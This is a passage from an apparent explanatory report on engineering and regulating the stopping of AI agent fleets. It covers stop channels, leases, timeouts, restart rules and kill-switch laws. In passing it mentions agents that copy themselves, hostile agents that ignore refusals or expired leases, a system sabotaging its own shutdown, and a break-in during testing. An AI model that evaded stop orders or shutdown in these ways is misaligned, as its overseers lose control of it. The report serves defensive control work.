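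The payment company would face the same problem under the approval rule described earlier. If each request takes a minute to review, one minute of the fault would create 20 hours of reviewing. If "Stop the fleet?" appears in the same list, the reviewer may not reach it in time.

The city's emergency services had a separate telephone line to Waymo, and it was slow too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling two hours and 36 minutes. The average call lasted 5 minutes, but one lasted 53, and callers spent most of the time on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing Waymo attributed the slow answers on both the hotline and the remote-help service to the surge in requests.

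Waymo's suspension of the service was a kind of override, and its effect took time to spread. Reports to the city about Waymo's cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Some of this lag may be delayed reporting, and SFMTA concedes that the city's records are not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars. Still, the cars had to park or return to their depots in waves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some cars were blocking others. Workers might therefore have had to free particular cars first, which would be overlooked if each car were treated as independent.

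### A separate channel

The most direct remedy is to give the stop a path that normal traffic does not use. For the payment fleet, this could be a second small server with its own line to the payment server. The agents, dashboards and monitors would have no access to this second server, so a surge in their traffic could not fill its queue. Operators would also need a login that works when the company's main login service is overloaded.

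A separate channel protects only against problems that don't also affect the main channel. Waymo's hotline had a different number, but the same power cut flooded it with calls. Two cables from different suppliers may run through the same trench, and two servers may depend on the same power supply. A stop order can also arrive promptly and then wait because the payment server itself is overloaded. Google's backup facilities avoided the congestion, but engineers had to travel to reach them, which would be far too slow for a 60-second deadline.

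The company gains more by using both channels at once. A duplicate stop order does no harm, unlike a duplicate payment. *The Tail at Scale* reports a Google test in which a program read 1,000 values from 100 servers and sent a second request whenever the first had gone unanswered for 10 milliseconds. The 99.9th-percentile read time fell from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2 percent more requests. The method works only if whatever delays one copy usually doesn't delay the other.

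Copies also help on a single lossy path. The control service could send every worker a small packet with the order ten times a second. At 33 percent independent loss, the chance that one worker would miss all ten copies in a given second is about 1 in 65,000, and at least one of the 200 workers would miss the order for a full second in about 0.3 percent of stops. With TCP, which doubles its wait after each loss, at least one of the 200 new connections would have four losses in a row, and a 15-second delay, in about 91 percent of stops. The advantage of sending copies shrinks if congestion drops every packet for several seconds.

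Opening connections before anyone needs them takes less work than building a second channel. A new connection requires an exchange of packets, and usually a lookup of the server's address and a further exchange to set up encryption, and a packet can be lost at any of these steps. A connection that is already open skips them and avoids the 3-second wait after a lost opening packet. But a lost packet on an open connection still causes a delay, the packets still cross the same congested link, and an idle connection can fail undetected until one end sends something. If the control server restarts, all 200 workers may also try to reconnect at once, causing another surge.

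### Going ahead of other work

A stop order with priority goes to the front of a shared queue. In the overloaded control server with 3,000 requests waiting, the order would wait only for the request in progress, and its average time at the server would fall from 30 seconds to about 20 milliseconds.

Giving a stop order priority in a queue shortens its wait only in that queue. The operator's login and permission check come before the stop order, so if they wait in the normal queue, the order starts late. Lower layers have their own queues, in which an urgent request can be stuck behind work that another program submitted earlier. *The Tail at Scale* explains that Google's storage servers therefore pass only a few operations at a time to the disk and keep the rest in a queue that they can reorder. The article also recommends breaking long jobs into pieces so that short, urgent ones can run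 in between.

Briscoe and colleagues also note that giving some packets priority makes no difference when most of the traffic at a bottleneck needs low delay. In an incident, alarms, status requests and calls to the bank can all look urgent, so the company should reserve the highest class for stop orders and prevent agents from labelling their own traffic. Sloss describes how Google's network in June 2019 was dropping large, less urgent transfers to protect small, urgent ones. Most users noticed little, but the engineers' repairs were still slow.

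Reserving capacity means keeping part of a server or link free for stop orders, whatever else is waiting. The reserve needed depends on how many messages a stop order requires. Suppose the company sets aside 10 of the control server's 100 requests a second. Sending a stop order to 200 workers takes 200 messages. If each message uses one reserved request, the last one leaves after 20 seconds, twice the delivery allowance. Reaching all workers within 2 seconds would take the server's entire capacity. If the order goes only to the payment server, it takes one message, and the small reserve is enough.

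Reserved capacity is idle almost all the time, so other teams are tempted to use it on busy days. It also protects only the component that has it, so a reserved share of the control server doesn't help if the network link behind it is full. An operator with no other duties is also reserved capacity, which the company loses as soon as that person begins to help with the backlog.

### Refusing other work

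Load shedding means that an overloaded server refuses some requests at once so that it can handle the rest in time. If 150 requests a second arrive at the control server and it refuses 60 of them, the remaining 90 take an average of 100 milliseconds each. But if each refusal takes 1 millisecond, the 60 refusals would use 6 percent of the server's time and raise the average to roughly 250 milliseconds, which is still about a hundredth of the 30-second wait without shedding.

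The server has to choose which requests to refuse before it has much information about them. If it picks at random, it refuses the stop order in 40 percent of cases. If it always refuses status reports and alarms first, the people who have to decide whether to stop may not get the information they need. Programs that retry immediately after a refusal bring the load back, so the refusal should specify how long to wait. The company has to check that programs obey, because a faulty or hostile agent may not.

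Refusing the agents' own requests first is the obvious choice for the payment fleet, because it slows the harm and clears the path for the stop order. It is safe only if the payment server holds any payment that the control server hasn't answered. If the payment server forwards such payments to keep business running, an overload would disable the check on wrong payments and let them all through. What a component does when it gets no answer should be decided along with its timeouts.

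Waymo says it can now mark a region that has lost power, so that its cars know the traffic lights are out and send fewer requests for confirmation. Internal alerts also warn staff when such requests suddenly increase. Marking regions should help in the next power cut, but if something else confused many cars at once, their requests would still go to the same group of people, and Waymo would depend on the alert and on how quickly its staff responded.

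## Timeouts, heartbeats and leases

A payment server that queries the control server about every payment will sooner or later get no answer. The control server may have crashed, the network may have dropped the query, or the reply may only be slow, and the payment server cannot distinguish these cases. It can only wait for a set time, the timeout, and then proceed as if no answer will come. Holding the payment at that point, the safe choice described earlier, keeps the stop working, but it also means a network fault can halt the fleet when nobody has ordered a stop.

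### Why a stop order has no guaranteed arrival time

There is no upper limit on how long a stop order can take to reach the agents, however often the sender repeats it. Repeating the order helps when the network drops occasional messages, but a cut cable blocks every copy until someone repairs it. Confirmations don't solve this, because when none arrives, the sender can't tell whether the network lost the order or only the confirmation, and so can't tell whether the agent is still making payments.

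Engineers can guarantee a limit on stopping time by letting the agent act only while it has a recent permission. The control server keeps renewing that permission, and stops the agent by no longer renewing it. The network can lose or delay messages, but it cannot create a renewal that the server never sent.

### From the watchdog to the lease

A watchdog is a timer outside the program it monitors. The program resets the timer at regular intervals, and if the timer reaches zero, it restarts or halts the program. This catches a program that has frozen, but not a payment agent that resets its watchdog on time while paying the wrong accounts.

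A dead-man's switch stops a system unless a person keeps pressing it. A train driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on when the pedal rises. The payment company could make its operator press a key every minute, so that the fleet would stop if the operator fell ill or left the room. But the switch detects only that something is pressing it. A driver who collapses onto the pedal may hold it down, and an operator who presses a key all day will soon do it without looking at the screen.

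Heartbeats sent at fixed intervals show that the sender and the link are still working. A separate rule sets what happens when they stop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents to report their state, has the server wait 2.5 intervals, enough for one lost heartbeat and some jitter, before it marks the agent unreachable and notifies observers. The agent may still be working. MIAX (2024), which runs options exchanges, treats a trading firm's connection as lost when three heartbeat responses are missing within three seconds. On another type of connection, the limit is two missing responses within a period the firm chooses. A function called Cancel on Disconnect can then withdraw the firm's open orders.

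Heartbeats from an agent help a server notice that the agent has crashed. To stop agents, heartbeats have to travel the other way, from the component that receives the operator's orders to the one that lets the agents act. They then renew a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. For the payment fleet, a lease works like this:

1. Every 2 seconds, the control server sends each worker a renewal stamped with the time of sending.
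2. Just before each payment, the worker checks that its latest renewal is younger than the lease length.
3. When the operator orders a stop, the control server sends no more renewals.
4. The latest renewal grows too old, and the worker refuses to start further payments.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method as a way to keep copies of shared files consistent. They claim that non-Byzantine failures, such as crashes and lost messages, then affect a system's performance but not its correctness, and that short leases keep the effect small. An agent that ignores its expired lease is a Byzantine failure, one in which a component breaks the rules. The expiry check therefore has to run in the worker's own software or at the payment server, where the agent cannot alter it, and the agent must have no way to issue renewals.

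### The longest time a lease can take

The worst case for a lease is

longest stop time = a + L + ε + u

- a is the time the operator's order needs to reach the control server. With the people on call authorized in advance, it is about 1 second.
- L is the lease length, counted from when the control server sent the renewal. To stop after three missed renewals, the company sets it to 6.5 seconds, which is three intervals plus half a second for a late message.
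- ε is the clock error, meaning how far the worker's clock may lag behind the control server's. Here it is 0.1 seconds.
- u is the longest action begun just before expiry. A payment takes 1 second to prepare and submit and 2 seconds at the bank, so u is 3 seconds.

Delivery takes 7.6 seconds of an allowed 10 and settling takes 3 of an allowed 5, for a total of 10.6 seconds. No network fault between the control server and the workers can lengthen the total. The operator's order still has to reach the control server, but the operator can now also stop the fleet, crudely, by switching that server off.

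The lease has to run from the time a renewal is sent, because the network can deliver an old renewal late. Suppose a renewal spends 20 seconds in a queue while the operator stops the fleet. If the worker counted from its arrival, it could keep making payments for another 6.5 seconds. Time stamps prevent this, but only if the clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by up to 1.7 seconds a day (Deochake, 2026, *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*). If one server's clock ran slow by that much for a month without correction, it would be about 52 seconds behind, and its 6.5-second lease would last about 58 seconds. A fast clock would end leases early and cause false stops.

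The company can avoid the problem by having each worker request its renewals and count from the moment it sent the request. Then only the clock's speed matters, and over 6.5 seconds the same drift adds about a tenth of a millisecond. This requires two messages per renewal and a clock that keeps running while the machine is suspended.

The last term of the formula has a limit only if the program acts promptly after its check. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a delay after such a check contributed to an outage in October 2025. A program that updates the network addresses of AWS's DynamoDB database service checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Because of unusual delays, the check was out of date by the time the program reached the main regional address, and it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process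 then deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the service in that region. A payment worker could similarly pass its lease check, stall for 30 seconds and then pay. To prevent this, the worker can write the lease's expiry time into each payment instruction, and the payment server can reject any instruction that arrives after that time.

Deochake tested a lease for agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and passes it to its sub-agents, which attach the newest one to every request. The service receiving the request checks the signature and age against its own clock, without contacting any other system. It accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, but because it counts in whole intervals, a heartbeat can be almost 40 seconds old before the service rejects it. In the tests, stopping took 39.2 seconds when the clocks agreed and 80 seconds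 when the service's clock was 45 seconds behind.

In a trial with shorter intervals, Deochake killed the parent of five workers using the model GPT-4o-mini. The workers made 48 tool calls in the next 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he recorded and could have continued for the rest of the hour. They made about four calls a second in both cases, so the whole benefit came from the earlier expiry. The tests confirm the arithmetic, but Deochake ran them on one workstation, so they don't cover a network spread over several sites.

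Leases also deal with agents that copy themselves, where a stop order may never reach every copy. Each copy needs its own lease renewals, and nobody sends them after a stop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the rule that a permission an agent passes on must expire no later than the agent's own, so agents can't gain time by delegating. When Deochake killed the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. The calculated limit was 20 seconds.

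The payment fleet's 200 workers need 100 renewals a second, which would use all the capacity of the previous section's control server if each took as much work as an ordinary request. In Deochake's design, the sender signs one heartbeat per interval and sends every recipient the same 168-byte copy. For this fleet, that comes to about 17 kilobytes a second, which a small separate server could handle.

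### Three missed beats or five

A short lease stops a faulty fleet sooner, but it also stops healthy agents whenever the network loses a few renewals in a row. If the network loses 1 percent of renewals independently, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. At 100 renewals a second across the fleet, a run of three losses begins about every 2.8 hours.

| Missed renewals before an agent stops | Time to stop, about | One false stop in the fleet every ... (independent losses) | The same, if losses cluster |
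|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 s | 1.7 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 6 s | 2.8 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 8 s | 12 days | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 10 s | 3.2 years | 3.1 hours |

If losses are independent, waiting for one more renewal makes false stops 100 times rarer and adds 2 seconds. Waiting for five almost eliminates them, but it takes 10 seconds, which uses up the whole delivery allowance before the operator's order reaches the control server. The 2.5 intervals in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* correspond to the first row. That rate of false stops is tolerable for a status display, but it would halt one payment agent or another every couple of minutes.

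The last column assumes the same 1 percent average loss, but a 10 percent chance that a renewal is lost if the previous one was. Under that mild clustering, five missed renewals give about as many false stops as three do without clustering. Real losses cluster because the congestion that drops one packet is often still there 2 seconds later. A 12-second outage loses six renewals for every worker behind the failed link, so all those agents stop in every row of the table.

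Deochake's simulation of 100 agents has the same weakness. With 10 percent independent loss and three tolerated misses, his protocol wrongly refused 0.15 percent of legitimate requests. He also simulated agents that pass heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded heartbeats to three others, 10.8 percent of requests failed whatever the loss rate, because about 11 of the 100 agents had no connection to the source. When each forwarded to five, no requests failed. The layout of the network mattered far more than the loss rate, so a company that knows only its average loss cannot predict how often false stops will occur.

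### A procedure for choosing the timeout

The company needs a lease short enough for the deadline and long enough for its network:

1. **Calculate the ceiling.** The delivery allowance is 10 seconds. The order takes 1 second to reach the control server and the clocks may differ by 0.1, so the lease can last at most 8.9 seconds.
2. **Measure the floor.** Each worker logs how old its last renewal is when the next one arrives, including on busy days and during maintenance. The company also decides how many false stops it can accept. For one a week across the fleet, the lease has to outlast all but one in 60 million of these gaps. Suppose the logs put that gap at 6.3 seconds.
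3. **Choose between them.** Four renewals plus half a second make 8.5 seconds, which fits.
4. **Repeat** whenever the deadline or the network changes.

If the same measurement had given 12 seconds, no timeout would fit between the floor and the ceiling, and the company would have to move one of them. Sending renewals every second lets the worker wait for six missed renewals in 6 seconds before it stops. With 1 percent independent loss, that means one false stop in about 160 years. Renewing more often doesn't help with a 12-second outage. A second path helps if it fails independently of the first. In Deochake's simulation, using two paths that each lost 10 percent reduced wrong refusals from 0.15 to 0.01 percent.

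Deochake gets the same improvement by issuing heartbeats for the next three intervals in advance, but that only lengthens the lease, because agents still hold up to 30 seconds' worth of valid heartbeats after a stop. He notes that the operator can withdraw the signing key, but that requires a message to every service that checks the key, and the lease was meant to make such messages unnecessary.

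Alternatively, the company can raise the ceiling by slowing the harm, as with the rate limits and queues described earlier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives riskier permissions shorter leases, for example 60 minutes to read data and 20 minutes to write it. The payment agents could have a one-hour lease to read invoices and a lease of a few seconds to pay, so a false stop would interrupt only payments.

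A limit on the number of actions protects against agents that speed up. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated agents performing 100 operations per time step after their permission was withdrawn. A 60-step lease let through 6,000 operations, while a permission limited to 50 operations let through 50, however fast the agents ran. The simulation mostly reproduces its built-in rule, but the rule is useful. With an 8.5-second lease, the payment company could lose up to $85,000 after the renewals stop, or $850,000 if a fault makes the agents ten times as fast. If each agent may make only one payment before it needs a new permission, the fleet can lose at most $100,000 at any speed.

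The count also needs an expiry time, since a slow agent could otherwise make its last payment days after the stop. It must also come out of a shared total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each also allowed one, so that together they buy two without either exceeding its limit. The paper proposes checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it in one indivisible step.

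### What a false stop costs

A false stop of one payment agent delays a payment by a few seconds if the worker holds it until the next renewal arrives. False stops are more disruptive if a person has to check each case, and more disruptive still if they kill an agent in the middle of a long task. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, the security company Check Point warns that shutting down an agent can leave a software migration or a customer's request unfinished, and that users will work around safeguards that interrupt them too readily. Check Point offers a method for steering agents back on course instead, so it has a reason to stress the harm of stopping them. Workarounds are still a serious risk, because an engineer annoyed by false stops can lengthen a lease from 8 seconds to 8 minutes by changing one line of configuration.

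The company can compare the costs of allowing three, four or five missed renewals. If a real fault occurs once a year, each extra missed renewal allowed adds 2 seconds of wrong payments, or $20,000 a year. If renewals are lost independently, moving from three to four avoids about 3,100 false stops a year, which is worthwhile if a false stop costs more than about $6.50. Moving from four to five avoids only 31 more, which is worthwhile only if a false stop costs more than about $650. Three is probably best if payments resume by themselves, but four is better if someone spends ten minutes on each false stop.

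Drone operators also plan for lost contact. A drone that loses its radio link cannot safely switch off its motors over a crowd, so the operator sets a lost-link procedure before take-off. Typically, the drone hovers briefly in case the link returns, then flies to a chosen point and lands. It can do all of this without the link, and people who know the procedure can predict where it will go. Some drones instead continue their mission, which may be reasonable over empty farmland but is like a payment agent that keeps paying after it loses contact.

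The payment fleet can also respond in stages. When a lease expires, the worker holds its payments, which is easy to reverse. After ten minutes of silence, the agents record the state of their work and exit. A hold can't last indefinitely because invoices fall due.

### Who may restart the system

A lease can expire because the network failed or because somebody ordered a stop, and the two cases need different restart rules. If nobody ordered a stop and the gap in renewals was short, the control server can resume renewals and the agents can continue without anyone's approval. After a stop order, only a person should be able to release the fleet, and a second person should have to agree. The control server therefore has to store the stop order where a crash won't erase it. If the server restarts and can't find the record, it should send no renewals until someone checks.

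If an agent resumes automatically, an unreliable connection can make it stop and start in rapid succession. During the October 2025 outage, the health checks used by AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, kept alternating between failure and success. The system repeatedly took healthy servers out of service and put them back, and the extra work slowed the checks further until engineers turned off automatic server removal. To limit repeated stops and starts, the payment company can require five renewals in a row before an agent resumes, which adds about 10 seconds to each false stop.

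A mass restart can create its own surge of work. In the same outage, AWS's management system lost its leases on the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. Running virtual machines were unaffected, because an expired lease only blocked changes and new launches. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. This took so long that leases timed out before the work finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected management servers. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the database recovered.

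A much smaller system failed in a similar way. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), 16 agent processes held leases that depended on heartbeats signed by a hardware security device. When the experimenters removed the device, the supervising software killed all 16, the first after 293 milliseconds. But when 16 agents started at once and each contacted the device directly, its answers got lost and all 16 halted, although the device was genuine. The developers now have one program on each machine contact the device and serve the rest.

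Suppose the payment fleet's control server needs a tenth of a second to check an agent before granting a new 8.5-second lease. It can grant 85 leases before the first one runs out, so if every renewal needed the same check, the server could keep at most 85 of the 200 agents working at once. Renewals therefore have to be much faster than first grants, and the company should bring the agents back in groups.

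A restarted agent may also retry a payment that has already gone through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes this danger for purchases after a timeout. The unique payment numbers described earlier prevent double payment only if the agent reuses the old number when it retries.

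## Writing the requirement, and what laws and standards ask for

With a lease, the payment company can calculate the longest time a stop can take, but it has to write that time into a requirement to bind the engineers who build the fleet, the supplier who hosts it and the auditor who checks it. Several AI laws and proposals use wording close to "the operator can stop the system immediately", which is so vague that almost any product would pass.

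### What a testable requirement has to fix

A requirement is testable if two people who time the same stop agree on whether it passed. Writing a testable requirement takes eight decisions, and the loose sentence specifies none of them.

| Decision | What "the operator can stop the system immediately" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Start event | Whether the clock starts when the operator presses the button, confirms the order, or when the control server records it |
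| End event | Whether the clock ends when the screen shows "stopped", when the last agent starts no new payment, or when the last payment clears |
| Time bound | How many seconds "immediately" means |
| Share of stops | Whether one stop in 100 may be late, and how late |
| Load and faults | Whether the promise holds during a traffic surge or with a server down |
| Agents covered | Whether it includes copies the agents have started and scripts they have left running |
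| Safe state | Whether the agents have to exit or may keep running with their payments on hold |
| Consequence of a miss | What happens to the fleet after a late stop, and who acts |

The start and end events should come from records the agents cannot change, such as the bank's, and be timed by clocks that agree. The time limit follows from how fast harm builds up.

The share of stops that are on time can mislead if the company counts all stops together. Suppose it requires 99.9 percent to be on time and measures 10,000 stops, 9,990 on quiet days and 10 during traffic surges. If every quiet-day stop is on time and every surge stop is late, the company meets its requirement even though every stop made in the conditions of a real emergency was late. It therefore needs to calculate the share separately for each set of conditions. The next section covers the difficulty of proving a share as high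 as 99.9 percent.

Also, requiring a set share of stops to finish on time doesn't limit how late the rest can be. If one stop in 1,000 may be late, that stop could take 16 seconds or an hour. When the deadline is hard, the requirement needs a second, longer time limit that applies to every stop.

### The payment fleet's requirement in full

With those decisions made, the company's requirement might read:

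1. The clock starts when an operator on call presses the stop button or the monitor sends a stop order, according to the log of the console or monitor.
2. The clock ends when the last payment made with the fleet's bank credentials has cleared, or the bank has cancelled or rejected it, according to the bank's records.
3. At least 999 stops in 1,000 take 15 seconds or less. No stop takes more than 25 seconds.
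4. Both bounds hold with all 200 agents working, and also when 150 requests a second reach the control server, when the network loses 2 percent of packets, or when any one server or link fails. The company counts late stops separately for each of these conditions.
5. A stop order covers the 200 agents, every agent they have started, and every other program that holds the fleet's bank credentials.
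6. In the safe state, the payment server forwards none of the fleet's payments to the bank. The agents may keep running while their payments wait in a queue. Releasing the queue takes two people.
7. At all times, the payment server forwards at most 20 of the fleet's payments a second and none above $500.
8. If the payment server has not confirmed the hold after 10 seconds, the console cuts its connection to the bank over a separate line. After a stop of more than 15 seconds, the company runs at most 100 agents until it has found the cause and passed a new test. After a stop of more than 25 seconds, the whole fleet stays on hold until then.

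The 15 seconds in clause 3 are the budget's 10 seconds for delivery plus 5 for settling. The 25-second bound adds the full 10-second margin, so a stop that takes 25 seconds still meets the 60-second deadline if detection and decision stay within their budgets. Clause 7 is needed because both bounds assume a loss of at most $10,000 a second. Without its cap, a fault that sped up the agents could cost the company far more than $600,000 even if the stop met clause 3. Running 100 agents after a late stop halves the harm rate and doubles the deadline to 120 seconds, which allows more time for repairs without halting all payments.

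The wording matters because any of the three designs from earlier sections could pass as "immediate" in a demonstration with one agent on a quiet morning. On a quiet day, workers that poll every 15 seconds can take 29 seconds to stop, which breaks both bounds. A check at the payment server takes at most 6 seconds and a lease 10.6, so both pass. During the surge described earlier, a stop order waited 17.5 seconds in the control server's queue. That delay would bring the payment-server design to 23.5 seconds and the lease to 28.1, and both would fail the 15-second bound. To meet clause 4, the company must let stop orders go ahead of other requests or send them by another route.

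Some buyers will want a stricter safe state than the one in clause 6. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations check, while agents are working as a team, that those told to stand down can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. The payment fleet would fail this check because its agents keep running during a hold. That is acceptable for agents that can do harm only through one server. The stricter definition is safer for an agent with access to e-mail, files and several banks, since nobody can be sure that one hold covers everything.

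### Five seconds in the rules for electronic trading

Trading firms in Europe work under written rules for stopping software. Their algorithms place orders to buy or sell faster than a person can follow, so a faulty algorithm can run up losses much as the payment fleet can. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every exchange and other venue to which it is connected, "immediately, as an emergency measure". The article has applied since 3 January 2018, according to *Article 12 Kill functionality*, an entry in Better Regulation's legal database.

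Measured against the eight decisions, Article 12 is precise about what a stop covers. The stop includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients, and the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which person or client is responsible for each order. The end point is also fairly clear, because an order that someone has already accepted is a completed trade, which the kill function does not affect. But the article sets no time limit in seconds, no share of stops that may be late and no load under which the function must work.

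Article 16 contains the regulation's well-known five-second limit, which requires the firm's monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of "the relevant event". The firm must then have a process to take remedial action "as soon as possible". The regulation therefore sets a numerical limit for detection but only a general requirement for decision, delivery and settling. One plausible reason is that an alert depends only on the firm's own software, whereas cancelling orders also depends on the venue's systems and on people. The European Commission's wording had the same split when the article was first adopted.

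How strict the five-second limit is depends on what counts as the relevant event. The payment fleet's monitor might raise its alarm only after $300,000 has gone to unknown accounts, which takes 30 seconds. If the relevant event is the total reaching that threshold, an alert five seconds later complies with the rule but comes 35 seconds after the first wrong payment, and the fleet's budget allows only 20. If the relevant event is the first wrong payment, the same rule is four times as strict as the budget.

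Other parts of the regulation make the kill function less critical. Firms must limit how often an algorithm can repeat a trading strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off, without anyone having to notice a problem, and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The payment company could copy this by having the payment server hold all payments once the fleet has sent 600 to accounts it had never paid before. That would cap the loss from such payments at $300,000, however long people took to react.

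Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and must review and test their continuity arrangements every year. They must periodically test their contact channels so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency. The rules for trading venues, as reproduced by Better Regulation, require each venue to have its own kill function, which can cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request. A firm whose own systems have failed can therefore still ask the venue to cancel its orders. For the payment fleet, the equivalent would be a bank that freezes the account on request.

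### How AI laws and guidance describe speed

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which contains the stop-button clause quoted at the start, sets no time limit. Perez points out that such requirements also rarely specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

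British advice is broader but no more exact. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice that organisations should be able to immediately halt an agent's autonomous activity. The advice also asks them to name who is responsible for the agents and to monitor higher-risk activity in real time. It is not binding, and the centre plans to replace it with formal guidance, which could usefully explain how an organisation can show that its halt is immediate.

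The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by an international group of researchers and officials (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), treats stopping as a basic duty of anyone who runs agents. Its companion report lists "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The document sets priorities for research and states that it is no substitute for policy. It also notes that practice is more mature for some principles than for others, and that responsibility is spread over developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. Clause 5 of the payment fleet's stop requirement may therefore need a counterpart in several contracts, because the company may rent the model from one firm and the servers from another.

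### The AI Kill Switch Act and its clocks

The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off all users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to do any of these. The bill sets many time limits.

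| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Department writes the rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment |
| Department publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides on that request | 5 days |
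| Company challenges an order in court | 60 days after the order |
| Company corrects a minor violation or technical defect without penalty | 30 days after discovering it |
| Company preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order | "as soon as practicable" |
| Company stops the system | None |

The phrase "as soon as practicable" covers the duties surrounding a stop, including the company's confirmation, but sets no time limit on the stop itself. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry or an inspection. Those checks could establish that the system had stopped, and probably when, but the auditor would have no legal time limit to compare the result with. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million for each day of the violation, so the bill penalizes delay by the day.

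An order could still contain its own deadline, because the Secretary must act in proportion to the nature and "immediacy" of the incident. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable, according to an Axios article that Perez cites. A deadline set during an emergency may suit the incident better than one written years before, but engineers cannot design a system to meet a limit they learn about only 90 minutes in advance.

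The bill covers few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The payment company would fall outside the bill, and only the supplier of its model might be covered. An incident would qualify if a system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The payment fleet would take 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to lose that much. Some incidents count regardless of damage, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, but the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not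 cover the incident that prompted it.

### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

At the end of November, the bill was in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass it before January, when the new Congress convenes and he joins the leadership of its Democratic majority. A second bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for monitoring AI agents and for letting people revoke the agents' access. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, finds little movement toward making any such standard law.

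Republican Senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track a bill that would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the country. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it by objecting, according to News. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that a House member introduced a bill with the same name eight days later. The agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

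California may act sooner. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In November 2026 his administration went further, recommending that state officials be able to order a halt to a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

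The orders would take effect immediately, even while a court reviews them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. "Immediately" refers to when the company's legal duty to obey begins, and the model might keep running for hours while the company's engineers work out how to comply. The recommendations need legislation, and the legislature returns on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin supports the plan and calls it much stronger than anything a government has proposed before.

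Judging by their text or reports on them, none of these laws and proposals specifies how many seconds stopping an AI system may take. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

### Whether the law should name a number

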